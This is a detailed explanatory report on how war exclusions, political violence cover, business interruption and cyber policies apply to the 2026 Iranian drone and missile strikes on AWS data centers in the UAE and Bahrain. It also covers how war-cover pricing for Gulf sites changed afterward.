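# War risk insurance and financing for Gulf AI data centers after the 2026 strikes on Amazon

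## The strikes on Amazon's data centers and who bears such a loss

War risk insurance covers war damage to property, which ordinary property policies almost always exclude. Shipowners have bought it for centuries. It became a pressing matter for data centers, the large buildings full of servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI), only in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three of them in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* called this the first disruption of its kind. All three sites served Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division and one of the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build or lease whole data centers.

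Gulf governments have staked a great deal on data centers. State-backed firms are building a campus in Abu Dhabi meant to add five gigawatts of computing, and the Saudi company Humain plans more than six, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. These projects need insurance and loans, but after March the price of war cover in the Gulf rose many times over and some foreign investors held back. Developers there now need to know how much the risk of war adds to the cost of building and who bears that cost.

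### The war and the strikes

American and Israeli forces started the war on Saturday 28 February 2026 with an attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. The start date comes from Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the date matches Bisnow's account of that weekend.

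The first hit on an Amazon site came the next day, at about half past four in the afternoon in the UAE. AWS did not mention Iran at first. It attributed the incident to "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire", and said the fire department had cut the power, including the generators, according to the notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. On 2 March AWS said that drones had struck two of its UAE facilities directly, and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. It reported structural damage, lost power and, in places, water damage from fighting the fires, according to the full statement in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a copy of AWS's status feed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran has since claimed it chose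 the sites deliberately. If the claim is true, an insurer should expect further attempts, which a stray drone would not imply.

Accounts differ on whether the strikes fell on one day or two. For Bahrain, time zones explain the difference. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), the incident log of a networking company that uses AWS, puts the first Bahrain errors at 9:56 p.m. Pacific time on 1 March. IsDown's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates* (2026) puts them at 5:56 a.m. on 2 March, which is the same minute in Universal Time. In Bahrain it was nearly nine in the morning on 2 March. The date of the hit on the second UAE site is harder to settle. Bisnow puts both direct hits on Sunday 1 March, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) puts one of them on 2 March. The timing matters because many policies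 treat all damage within a set number of hours as a single event, with one deductible (the first part of the loss, which the owner bears) and one maximum payment.

*AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, after more drone activity. Alkira logged faults in another part of AWS's Bahrain network at the same time. AWS dates that second failure to April. The equipment may have faltered in March and failed in April, but that is a guess.

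In April Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, threatened technology companies operating in the region. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, name Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google among them. The list of 18 also included G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, according to w.media. A day after the threat, a strike again hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

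A ceasefire followed the same month, and in June Washington and Tehran signed an interim peace agreement. In July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and by the 21st renewed attacks had nearly wrecked the June agreement (Choukeir, Abdallah and Elwelly, 2026, *Iran's Forces Attack Bahrain and Kuwait After US Hits Iranian Ports*). That day the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim could not verify this, and AWS's status page did not confirm it.

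Better evidence came about a week later, when Bloomberg checked satellite pictures released by Iran of two damaged data centers, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Iran's pictures were sharp, and Bloomberg also found damage in independent, coarser images from the European Space Agency, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICT Business reports that the conflict monitor ACLED recorded hits at Askar on 18 and 21 July and at Zallaq on 24 July. A Chinese summary, CFi.CN's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), adds an attack on Zallaq on 22 July. It is therefore fairly well established that both sites were damaged, but not that they were destroyed, because an adjuster can learn little about the servers from coarse pictures of the roof. In early September American and Iranian forces were again exchanging strikes.

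### What AWS has restored

AWS sells computing by region and divides each region into availability zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones are physically separate so that if a fire or power cut disables one, the others keep running. In March the drones disabled two of the three UAE zones at nearly the same time, along with one in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services faltered. Banking, payments and delivery apps in the region went down with them.

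AWS first expected the Bahrain repair to take hours, then at least a day. On 30 April it told customers that restoration in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months and that it had suspended billing (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September it said it could not restore access to anything that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one UAE zone, mec1-az2. AWS said the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Dalatey, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War*, 2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones. AWS had said in early March that one of them, mec1-az1, was running normally, but by September it counted that zone among those affected.

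News reports differ on how many buildings this involved. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reports that AWS cannot restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and notes that AWS lists three sites in Bahrain. Dalatey reports one facility in Bahrain and one zone in the UAE. A zone may contain several data centers, so one count cannot be converted into the other. The July reports do not resolve this, because AWS identifies its zones by code, not by town. The missiles at Zallaq and Askar may well have hit buildings that AWS had already lost the use of in the spring.

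AWS's statement was also narrower than the headlines, covering only access to data and computing resources. AWS did not write off the buildings. It is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE and says it remains committed to its Bahrain customers in the long term. An insurer would want to separate damage to a building from loss of the data inside it, because they are different claims and property policies often pay little or nothing for data.

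On 18 November, more than eight months after the first strike, Sentivel's copy of the status feed still showed a major outage in both regions. It is unclear whether any UAE service came back between then and early December. AWS does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027, and its September notices gave no reopening date for either country.

### Who has money in a data center

Amazon's loss is only part of the total, because a data center often has no single owner. The Askar site houses AWS equipment, but Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs it. The Abu Dhabi campus involves more companies. Khazna, a developer that G42 backs, is delivering the buildings, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that its Stargate UAE project would occupy a gigawatt of the campus. Fattah and colleagues report that G42 is among the companies that can now buy advanced American chips without asking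 Washington's permission each time.

| Party | What it has in the site | What it can lose in a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The plot and the ground rent | Rent, if the developer stops paying. The land survives. |
| Developer | The building, with its power and cooling | The cost of rebuilding, and rent in the meantime |
| Tenant | The right to use the building, and the business it runs there | Sales to its own customers, and the cost of moving elsewhere |
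| Owner of the chips | The servers | The equipment, and income until replacements arrive |
| Lender | A loan secured on the site | Interest and principal, with damaged property as security |
| Cloud customer | Data and software on the servers | Working time, the cost of moving, and any data without a copy elsewhere |

These losses do not occur at the same time or in proportion to one another. For example, a tenant whose servers are down would like to stop paying rent, but the developer still has a loan to service. Who bears the loss depends on the lease, which often has a force majeure clause excusing a party from performing when an event beyond its control prevents it. The developer loses the rent if the clause excuses the tenant; otherwise the tenant pays for a building it cannot use. Either might buy business interruption cover, which insures income lost while damaged property is out of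 use, but the developer would be insuring its rent and the tenant the income from its servers.

The chips in an AI data center usually cost more than the building, and they may belong to someone who owns no part of it. They are also easier to ruin. AWS reported water damage from fire suppression, which may leave servers beyond repair even if a contractor can dry out and repair the concrete frame.

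Cloud customers had some of the most permanent losses. TeleGeography notes that they are responsible for their own remote backups. Most AWS customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before the second zone failed. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that those who had not moved and kept no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. The building's insurance does not cover these customers because they have no stake in the building.

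A hyperscaler that builds for itself with its own cash is developer, tenant and chip owner at once, and has no lender. Amazon can absorb the loss of a few sites, but a developer with one campus and a large loan cannot absorb the loss of that campus. Such developers often borrow through project finance, in which the lender relies on one project's income for repayment and takes security over that project's assets, with little or no claim on the sponsors, the companies behind it. If a missile strike stops the rent, the loan payments stop too, so the lender will ask about war insurance before it signs.

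### The terms of the insurance

An ordinary property policy contains a war exclusion, a clause that removes cover for damage caused by war. An owner can insure against that damage by buying political violence insurance, which covers physical damage, and often lost income, from war, terrorism, rebellion or riot. The price of cover against war damage is the war premium, and the most the policy will pay is its limit.

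Insurers compare the prices of policies of different sizes by the rate on line, which is the yearly premium divided by the limit. An owner who pays $1 million a year for a limit of $100 million pays a rate on line of 1%. The rate doesn't show how much of the site the policy protects. If the site cost $1 billion to build, a $100 million limit leaves $900 million uncovered. So a buyer also has to ask about capacity, the total limit that insurers together will offer on one site or in one region.

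Capacity depends on reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their risk. An insurer that sells a policy with a $50 million limit may keep only a fraction of the risk and pay reinsurers to take the rest. If the reinsurers withdraw, the insurer has to keep more of the risk or offer less cover, even when its opinion of the site has not changed.

Both worry about accumulation, which is exposure to many losses that a single event or war could cause together. AWS's engineers, for example, had sensibly separated the zones so that an ordinary accident would disable only one, but an attacker in a war can aim at all of them. By AWS's own account, four of the six zones in the two countries had suffered damage or disruption by the end of April. An insurer that treats ten Gulf data centers as ten separate risks is likewise assuming that one event won't damage several of them.

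### Witkoff's "risk premium"

The phrase "risk premium" became attached to these events after Steve Witkoff, a US presidential envoy, reportedly warned that the Gulf now carried one because data centers and similar infrastructure there might be "blown up". He was speaking at the Future Investment Initiative's Priority summit in Miami Beach on 25–27 March, less than four weeks into the war. The audience was largely investors. FII Institute's *Capital in Motion* (2026), the organizer's report, counts 1,707 attendees and lists finance first among their industries. The evidence for Witkoff's remark is thinner than for the president's own speech there, which the US government published in transcript as *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Future Investment Initiative* (Trump, 2026). Witkoff's remark comes from an opinion column in Semafor by Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's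 law school. Ma quotes the two phrases but gives no figure for the premium.

In ordinary speech the phrase could mean either the war premium, which an owner pays to an insurer, or the risk premium in the financial sense, which is the extra return an investor or lender demands for bearing a risk. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, had the second in mind at the same summit when he said that investors would be looking for "risk-adjusted returns".

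The war premium can be much smaller than the risk premium, as an invented example shows. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, funded by $700 million of debt and $300 million of the investors' own money. The owner buys a war limit of $200 million at a rate on line of 1%, so the war premium is $2 million a year. The lender, nervous about the region, adds half a percentage point to the interest rate, or $3.5 million a year. The investors want a return two percentage points higher than they would accept in a quieter place, which adds another $6 million a year. The war premium is then less than a fifth of the $11.5 million total, so insurance prices alone leave out most of the cost. But if the owner bought enough cover to protect the whole loan, the lender might drop its extra half point, so the war premium would rise and the risk premium would fall. Adding the change in loan margins to the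 change in insurance prices before and after March can therefore count the same danger twice.

Part of the extra return covers expected losses rather than compensating investors for their dislike of risk. Suppose an investor would accept 8% a year on a safe site and thinks a Gulf site has a 1% chance each year of a total loss that no insurance covers. To average 8%, the investor needs a return of 1.08/0.99 − 1, or about 9.1%, in years without a loss. That is 1.1 points more than on the safe site. With a 10% chance of loss, the required return rises to 20%, which few projects could pay.

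Ma, who thinks the Gulf's plans will survive the war, points out that only three of the 233 data centers operating across the region (1.3%) were affected in March. That is a reasonable starting estimate of the risk to a randomly chosen Gulf data center, but it is much too low for an American hyperscaler's site in Bahrain, because Iran has threatened such companies by name and two-thirds of AWS's zones in the two countries were disrupted within two months. Neither figure is a yearly probability of total loss. Some of the damage was partial, and next year's risk depends mostly on whether the war continues, which can't be predicted from the number of past hits.

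## Working out which policy pays for a drone or missile strike

A data center can have half a dozen insurance policies, and the developer, the tenant and the lender may each have bought some of them. After a strike, a claims adjuster, who works out what an insurer owes, usually starts with the ordinary property policy because it tends to have the highest limit. If a war exclusion stops that policy from paying, the adjuster looks for a terrorism extension, then for political violence insurance, and then for political risk insurance, which protects investors and lenders against acts such as expropriation. Business interruption cover is normally part of one of these policies and pays only if that policy covers the physical damage. The adjuster checks cyber insurance last because it mainly covers losses from malicious software.

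Policies set deadlines for reporting a loss, so it is safer for the owner to notify every insurer in the first few days, including those that look unlikely to pay, without waiting for the adjuster to finish.

| Policy | What must happen | What it usually pays | Likely result after an Iranian strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Physical damage from any cause the policy does not exclude | Repair or replacement | Nothing, if it has a war exclusion |
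| Terrorism extension | Damage by people with political, religious or ideological aims | Repair, sometimes lost income | Probably nothing, because the attacker is a state |
| Political violence | Damage from a cause on the policy's list | Repair, and often lost income | Payment up to the limit, if the list includes war |
| Political risk | Expropriation, blocked transfers or a state's breach of contract | The investor's or lender's loss | Nothing, unless the buyer added political violence |
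| Business interruption | Insured damage that stops income | Lost profit and continuing costs | The same answer as the policy it belongs to |
| Cyber | An attack on computer systems, or their failure | Data recovery and lost income | Usually nothing |

Political violence insurance, which is easily confused with political risk insurance, covers damage to the site and can also pay the cost of resuming work, according to Marsh's *Middle East conflict*, a broker's guide for data center owners. Political risk insurance protects the investment. It might pay if a government seized an undamaged data center or stopped the owner from sending rent abroad. If the buyer has added political violence cover, the policy can also pay after a drone strike, but the amount depends on the value of the investor's stake or on the missed loan payments, either of which can differ a good deal from the repair bill.

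### The wording of the war exclusion

Large sites usually have "all risks" property policies, which cover any physical loss they do not specifically exclude. The owner only has to show that physical damage happened while the policy was in force. The insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies.

One widely used exclusion is NMA 464, which dates from 1938 and comes from Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where specialist insurers write much of the world's war cover. It excludes loss "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through or in consequence of" a list of events, beginning with "war, invasion, acts of foreign enemies, hostilities (whether war be declared or not)". The insurer therefore doesn't have to show that anyone declared war. The exclusion probably applies even if neither the UAE nor Bahrain was fighting Iran when the drones arrived, because "hostilities" between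 Iran and the United States are enough and the clause does not say where they must take place.

After the September 2001 attacks, the London market produced a broader clause, NMA 2918, which excludes terrorism as well as war, so an owner gains nothing by arguing that a strike was terrorism and not war. The exclusion applies "regardless of any other cause or event contributing concurrently", so the owner cannot recover by pointing to a second cause such as a faulty sprinkler. The clause is also meant to reverse the burden of proof, so that if the insurer alleges that the exclusion applies, the owner has to show that it doesn't.

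Exclusions like these are normal. In *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, Abuwasel (2026), a disputes lawyer who practices in the UAE courts, warns that standard property and business interruption policies frequently exclude acts of war, and advises companies to buy specialist cover. The advice is sound, but it came on 12 March, so any owner who followed it would have been buying during the war.

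### War, terrorism and the Guard's claim of responsibility

Some owners buy back terrorism cover as an extension to the property policy or as a separate policy. A common London wording, LMA 3030, defines terrorism as an act by "any person or group(s) of persons" for political, religious or ideological purposes. The crew that launched the drones could fit that definition, but the same wording excludes war and hostile acts by governments, so the claim depends on whom the crew was working for.

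According to Abuwasel, the IRGC claimed responsibility for the March attacks and said it targeted the data centers because they supported American military and intelligence networks. This hurts an owner who has only terrorism cover, because the IRGC was describing an attack by a state's forces on an enemy's military support during a war. The United States has listed the IRGC as a foreign terrorist organization since 2019, but that is a weak argument for the owner because the policy uses its own definition, not a government's list, and an organization on such a list can still be an army.

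The IRGC's claim of responsibility isn't conclusive. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hit or outage. An adjuster would want the wreckage, radar tracks and the host government's account of where the drones came from. In a civil case, however, the insurer only has to show that an Iranian state attack is more likely than not. Iran was firing at several Gulf states that weekend, so an insurer could probably do that even without the IRGC's claim. To dispute the attribution despite that claim, the owner would need some reason to think the IRGC took credit for somebody else's drones.

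Attribution would matter much more if an Iraqi militia friendly to Iran launched a drone during a ceasefire and nobody claimed it. The strike looks like an act of war if Tehran ordered it, and like terrorism if the militia acted alone. If the owner had $100 million of terrorism cover from one insurer and $30 million of war cover from another, and the strike caused $100 million of damage, $70 million of the payout would depend on who gave the order. The best evidence of that may be in an intelligence service's files, and each insurer has a reason to say that the other should pay. In *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, the law firm Browne Jacobson expects more scrutiny of the line between war and terrorism, and thinks that results will depend on the wording of each policy and the facts of each case.

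An owner can avoid most of the uncertainty about which policy pays by buying war and terrorism cover in one political violence policy, with the same insurers and the same limit for both. Some buyers take only the terrorism and riot parts to save money, so a policy with that name may not cover war. Full war cover usually excludes war between any of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. A war between the United States and Iran doesn't trigger this exclusion, but the owner could lose cover if Russian or Chinese forces joined in.

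An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over the owner's right to sue whoever caused the damage, but that right is worth very little after a war loss. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned the cables got no compensation, because the tribunal held that a legitimate act of war overrode its property rights. A war insurer should therefore expect to recover none of what it pays, whereas a fire insurer can sometimes recover money from a careless contractor.

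### Applying the policies to the March damage

After a direct hit, like those on two of AWS's UAE facilities, a political violence policy that includes war should pay for repairs, but only to the property it lists. A developer's policy would normally list the building and its power and cooling equipment, so the owner of the servers needs separate cover for them.

The payout also depends on the value the owner declared. Marsh warns that changing prices can leave declared values too low, which reduces what owners can claim. Many policies cut the payment in proportion. For example, an owner who declares $200 million for equipment that would now cost $250 million to replace has insured 80% of its value. If a strike does $50 million of damage, the insurer pays $40 million, even though the loss is far below the policy limit.

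Business interruption cover then pays for lost income, though often not all of it. Suppose a developer loses $5 million a month in rent and the building is out of use for nine months. The policy has a one-month waiting period and stops paying six months after the strike. The developer receives five months' rent, or $25 million, and loses the other $20 million. AWS's Gulf regions were still showing major outages after more than eight months, so six months of cover would not have been enough there.

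The adjuster also has to decide how many occurrences there were. LMA 3030 treats all losses at the insured property within 72 consecutive hours, from the same purpose or cause, as one occurrence. The first hit in the UAE and the first errors in Bahrain were about 17.5 hours apart. A 72-hour clause would group all the damage of 1 and 2 March, so the disagreement over the date of the second UAE hit wouldn't matter. The hits recorded at Askar on 18 and 21 July came about three days apart, so their exact times could decide whether the owner had one claim or two under such a clause.

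In Bahrain, a drone came down near an AWS facility and damaged it. If the blast from a near miss breaks a transformer on the site, the owner has physical damage and the claim proceeds as it would after a direct hit. If the drone hits a public substation two kilometers away, the data center may lose power without any damage on its own site. Ordinary business interruption cover doesn't pay for that loss, even as part of a political violence policy. The owner needs an extension for damage to utilities, which insurers usually cap at a much smaller sum and sometimes restrict to damage within a set distance of the site.

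The UAE fire department's decision to cut the power, including from generators, raises a similar problem. At a burning building, the shutdown is part of the loss from the strike. But if firefighters cut the power to an undamaged building next door, its owner would need cover for losses caused by a public authority's orders.

An owner without these extensions might argue that loss of functionality counts as "physical loss or damage". *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, a note by McGuireWoods, an American law firm that acts for policyholders, advises operators to preserve this argument if they shut down to protect their equipment when the grid is unstable or cooling runs short. Most American courts rejected a similar argument after the Covid-19 closures, when restaurants and shops claimed for undamaged premises that they could not use. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only establish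 that there was a loss, and the insurer could still rely on the war exclusion.

Ordinary property policies commonly cover water damage, but the NMA 464 war exclusion probably rules out a claim for the water damage in the UAE. The water came from fighting fires that the drones had started, so the damage fits the clause's phrase "in consequence of", and few adjusters would treat it separately from the strikes. By the same reasoning, political violence insurance should pay for the soaked servers as well as the hole in the roof.

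Damage that occurs after a strike may not count as caused by it. For example, if a contractor floods a repaired server hall in June, the ordinary property policy may well have to pay. It is harder to tell which policy covers corrosion. Wet equipment left for months in an unsafe building keeps deteriorating, and the insurer may say that the owner should have dried or moved it. Photographs and humidity readings from the first weeks would help settle that dispute, provided someone could enter the building to take them.

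### Why cloud customers often recover nothing

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and the ride-hailing company Careem were among the businesses that reported outages in March, according to Abuwasel. Customers like these can lose a lot of money even if their own offices are undamaged. For example, a hypothetical delivery company might lose $2 million of business while AWS is down. Its property policy covers damage to its own property, but the damaged servers belong to someone else.

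The company may have contingent business interruption cover, which insures income lost when damage at a supplier's site stops the supplier from delivering. McGuireWoods expects disputes over how broadly a policy defines such a site, called "dependent property", and how direct the supplier must be. AWS is a direct supplier to a company that buys computing from it, but an indirect one to a company that uses a payments service running on AWS. Many policies don't cover losses from damage to an indirect supplier's site.

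A customer that passes this test usually faces the war exclusion next. Contingent cover normally applies only to the kinds of damage the policy would insure at the customer's own premises. If the policy wouldn't pay for a drone strike on the delivery company's office, it won't pay for one on AWS either. A customer without contingent cover has no claim even after an ordinary fire at the data center. The title of Wood (2026), *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, describes the same problem for outages in general.

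Many cyber insurance policies pay for income lost when a cloud provider's systems fail, and they don't require physical damage. But insurers commonly exclude failures caused by physical damage or a power cut, and they exclude war separately. One of the Lloyd's market's model clauses, LMA 5567A, excludes loss arising directly or indirectly from war, which it defines as armed conflict involving physical force. That definition covers a drone strike that disables a cloud region, even if no hacking is involved.

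If a cyberattack causes the outage, it is again hard to establish who was responsible. *Middle East conflict tests cyber war exclusions, S&P warns* (Recamara, 2026) reports, from a March brief by the credit rating agency S&P, that war exclusions are now common in standalone cyber policies, particularly in London, but that attackers often work through proxies or loosely organized activists. An insurer may call the attack a state operation, which the policy excludes, while the customer calls it a crime, which the policy covers. McGuireWoods warns that some insurers may try to use the exclusion when a state's involvement is alleged but unproven. LMA 5567A lets the parties consider any reasonable evidence, including an official attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers are, though that government may have diplomatic reasons not to name anyone.

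Recamara also reports that some brokers have sought to restore at least some cover for "collateral damage" from wartime cyber operations. That cover could help a bank accidentally hit by malware, but not one whose servers were destroyed by a drone. S&P had seen no public reports of large insured cyber losses from the war by 11 March, so the exclusions had not yet been tested on a large claim.

The last possible payer is AWS itself, whose standard service agreements offer credits against future bills when a service is unavailable for too long. The credit cannot exceed the customer's bill. If the delivery company pays AWS $50,000 a month, a full month's credit would cover 2.5% of its $2 million loss. AWS might not owe any credit, because the agreements exclude outages from causes outside its reasonable control.

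A customer could arrange in advance for a political violence insurer to cover income it would lose if AWS's Gulf sites were damaged, but many had no reason to think of it. Abuwasel says many of the affected companies had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and didn't know their work was running there. For most customers, a working copy of their systems in a distant region is probably worth more than an insurance claim, since it keeps the business open. Some cannot keep one because Gulf governments require certain public-sector data to stay inside their borders.

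### Merck and AerCap

Two court rulings come up often in arguments over war exclusions. The first, *Merck v. Ace*, concerned NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. The United States and several allies blamed Russia. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its all-risks property policies, and its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its forces. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack on the customers of a commercial accounting program was not enough, whoever was behind it.

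Browne Jacobson thinks the decision has significant implications for similar wordings. That is true of cyber claims under older policies, but I would not expect it to help the owner of a bombed building. The court's reasoning depended on the absence of military action, and an attack with armed drones launched by a branch of Iran's forces is military action, even if the owner points out that AWS, like Merck, is a civilian company with mostly civilian customers. The court also did not decide how an insurer proves that a state carried out an attack, because the answer made no difference under its reading of the exclusion. The remaining insurers settled in early 2024, before New Jersey's highest court could hear the case. Lloyd's had already told its insurers to use more explicit exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks.

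The second ruling came from the High Court in London in June 2025. After the invasion of Ukraine, Russian airlines kept more than a hundred aircraft and many engines belonging to AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor. AerCap's policy had an all-risks section and a war-risks section with a lower limit, and AerCap claimed first under the all-risks section, for about $2 billion. The judge found that the aircraft were lost on 10 March 2022, when a Russian government order banned their export. He treated this as a government restraint, which the war section covered, so AerCap recovered a little over $1 billion.

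The judge in the AerCap case ruled that if a war risk is one effective cause of a loss and the all-risks cover excludes it, the all-risks cover does not pay, even if another cause was equally important. So under English law, a data center owner who blames poor fire doors as well as the drone still has a war claim, subject to the lower war limit. AerCap could claim under the war section of its policy, but an owner who bought only ordinary property cover would recover nothing.

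But the case concerned a government keeping intact aircraft, so it gives little guidance on blast damage or on distinguishing terrorism from war. It also does not bind courts in the UAE or Bahrain, whose law may govern a local insurer's policy.

### What Amazon lost and whether it was insured

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for January to March, gives the first official indication of the cost. "Other operating expense (income), net" was $447 million, up from $308 million a year earlier. Amazon attributes this expense mainly to damaged data centers in the Middle East, other asset impairments and the amortization of intangible assets, but does not give separate amounts.

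The charge for the strikes was therefore probably below $447 million. The $139 million rise from the year before is not a reliable estimate of the charge, because the other items in the line also change from year to year. The line is also a net figure, so any income recorded there would offset part of the expense. The whole $447 million is about 3% of AWS's $14.2 billion operating income that quarter.

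An accounting charge also differs from an insurance claim. Accountants write off a damaged asset's depreciated book value, but an insurer that has promised to replace old equipment with new has to pay today's price, which may be much higher. The cost of a new building appears in the accounts later, as an investment.

Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*, citing Forbes, reports that customer credits cost Amazon about $150 million. A company would normally record such credits as a reduction in sales, not as an operating expense, so they should not be part of the $447 million. The figure is plausible, but Amazon's first-quarter filing doesn't mention the credits, and they would be too small to notice in AWS's quarterly sales, at only 0.4% of $37.6 billion.

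The report that Amazon's insurance did not cover the damage has even weaker support. Moneywise relies on Tom Harper, a data center specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, who told Forbes, "Typically, a policy excludes war." Harper was describing policies in general and did not say what Amazon had bought. A company with an ordinary property policy may also have political violence insurance.

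Amazon does not say in the filing whether it had war cover, made a claim or received an insurance payment. It lists armed hostilities among the possible causes of interruptions and warns that "our insurance may not provide sufficient coverage to compensate for related losses". Companies routinely publish such warnings, so this is not evidence that Amazon was uninsured. The lack of any reported insurance payment is only weak evidence of that, since large claims often take many months and the quarter ended only 30 days after the first strike. Amazon could also have chosen to carry the risk itself, as it held $143 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March.

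The first-quarter charge leaves out much of what followed. On 30 April, the day after Amazon signed the filing, AWS told customers that repairs would take months. The July damage in Bahrain and AWS's September finding that it could not restore some customers' data fall in later quarters, as does most of the revenue AWS gave up by suspending bills.

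## Pricing war cover for a Gulf site

An owner whose property policy excludes war has to buy political violence insurance, which by early April 2026 cost about 20 times as much as it had in February. Joe Peiser, who runs the Risk Capital business at the insurance broker Aon, estimated that a $100 million policy against war and terrorism would have cost $250,000 a year before the fighting (a rate on line of 0.25%) and cost $5 million by 2 April (5%) (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*).

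Peiser's price was for Gulf property in general, including hotels and energy plants. No insurer or broker seems to have published a quote for a particular Gulf data center, so anyone pricing cover for one has to adjust quotes for other buildings.

### Quotes before the war and in March

War cover was cheap in February partly because insurers were competing for business. Lloyd's syndicates and specialist agencies had added about £350 million of capacity, and political violence rates had fallen by 8% on average, according to Lockton's *Political Violence Market Update 2026*. Lockton is another large broker, and its average covers many countries besides the Gulf states.

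Some insurers stopped quoting when the war started. *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reported on 4 March that political risk underwriters were accepting no new political violence business in key Gulf states. Others kept selling at much higher prices. By 5 March, $10 million of cover on a $20 million project cost about $500,000, up from less than $100,000, according to *Gulf Firms Seek Millions In Political Violence Coverage Amid Rising Tensions* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

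That is roughly a fivefold rise from just under 1%, whereas Peiser's quote is a twentyfold rise from 0.25%, but both end at 5%. The current rate is more useful to a buyer than the multiple, because pre-war prices varied so much from site to site. The two quotes suggest that the price reached 5% within a week of the first attack and was still about there a month later, although they come from different people and probably describe different buildings.

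### S&P's 6% to 8% of property value

A second figure from early April looks higher. Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) prices war cover for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of property value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime. The figure comes from S&P, but it reached Business Insurance through The Wall Street Journal and MSN, and the brief does not explain what S&P meant by property value.

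A premium can be quoted as a percentage of the limit or of the property's full value, so it matters which one S&P meant. In the March example, the $500,000 premium was 5% of the $10 million limit but 2.5% of the $20 million project. If S&P's 6% to 8% refers to full value and the owner insured half the building, the rate on line would be 12% to 16%. For a $1.2 billion data center with a $100 million limit, 6% of full value would be $72 million a year, and nobody would pay that for $100 million of cover.

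S&P therefore probably meant the price of insuring a property for its full value, so the limit equals the value and its 6% to 8% is a rate on line too. The figure still isn't directly comparable to Peiser's, because he priced a policy of a fixed size while S&P gave a range for real estate, and a hotel near an American base in Bahrain should cost more to insure than a warehouse in western Saudi Arabia. It seems safest to read the two together as a range of 5% to 8% for early April, not as evidence that prices were still climbing.

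### From the April ceasefire to the autumn

Prices stayed high after the ceasefire of 8 April. In late May, Howden Re's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a reinsurance broker's market review, still put political violence prices at "multiples of prior pricing". The review also explains why insurers were slow to cut them. It put the war's political violence claims at $2 billion to $3 billion, while insurers worldwide collect $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year for this kind of cover.

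Prices may have eased a little in June, around the time of the interim peace agreement. Rishi Thapar, head of political violence insurance at Lockton, saw "early signs of pricing improvement" but expected the market to adjust gradually (Recamara, 2026, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*). Another executive thought underwriters would want two to four weeks of confirmed calm before cutting prices at all, and perhaps several months before returning to pre-war rates. Fighting resumed in the Strait of Hormuz on 27 June, before they had seen that much calm.

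Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 July. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion* describes upward pressure on rates at that renewal and says many reinsurers were turning down Middle Eastern risks that involved Western interests. Some new insurers were entering the business, which would normally push prices down. Howden Re gives no rate, and no one else gives one for the weeks in July when missiles damaged the two data centers in Bahrain.

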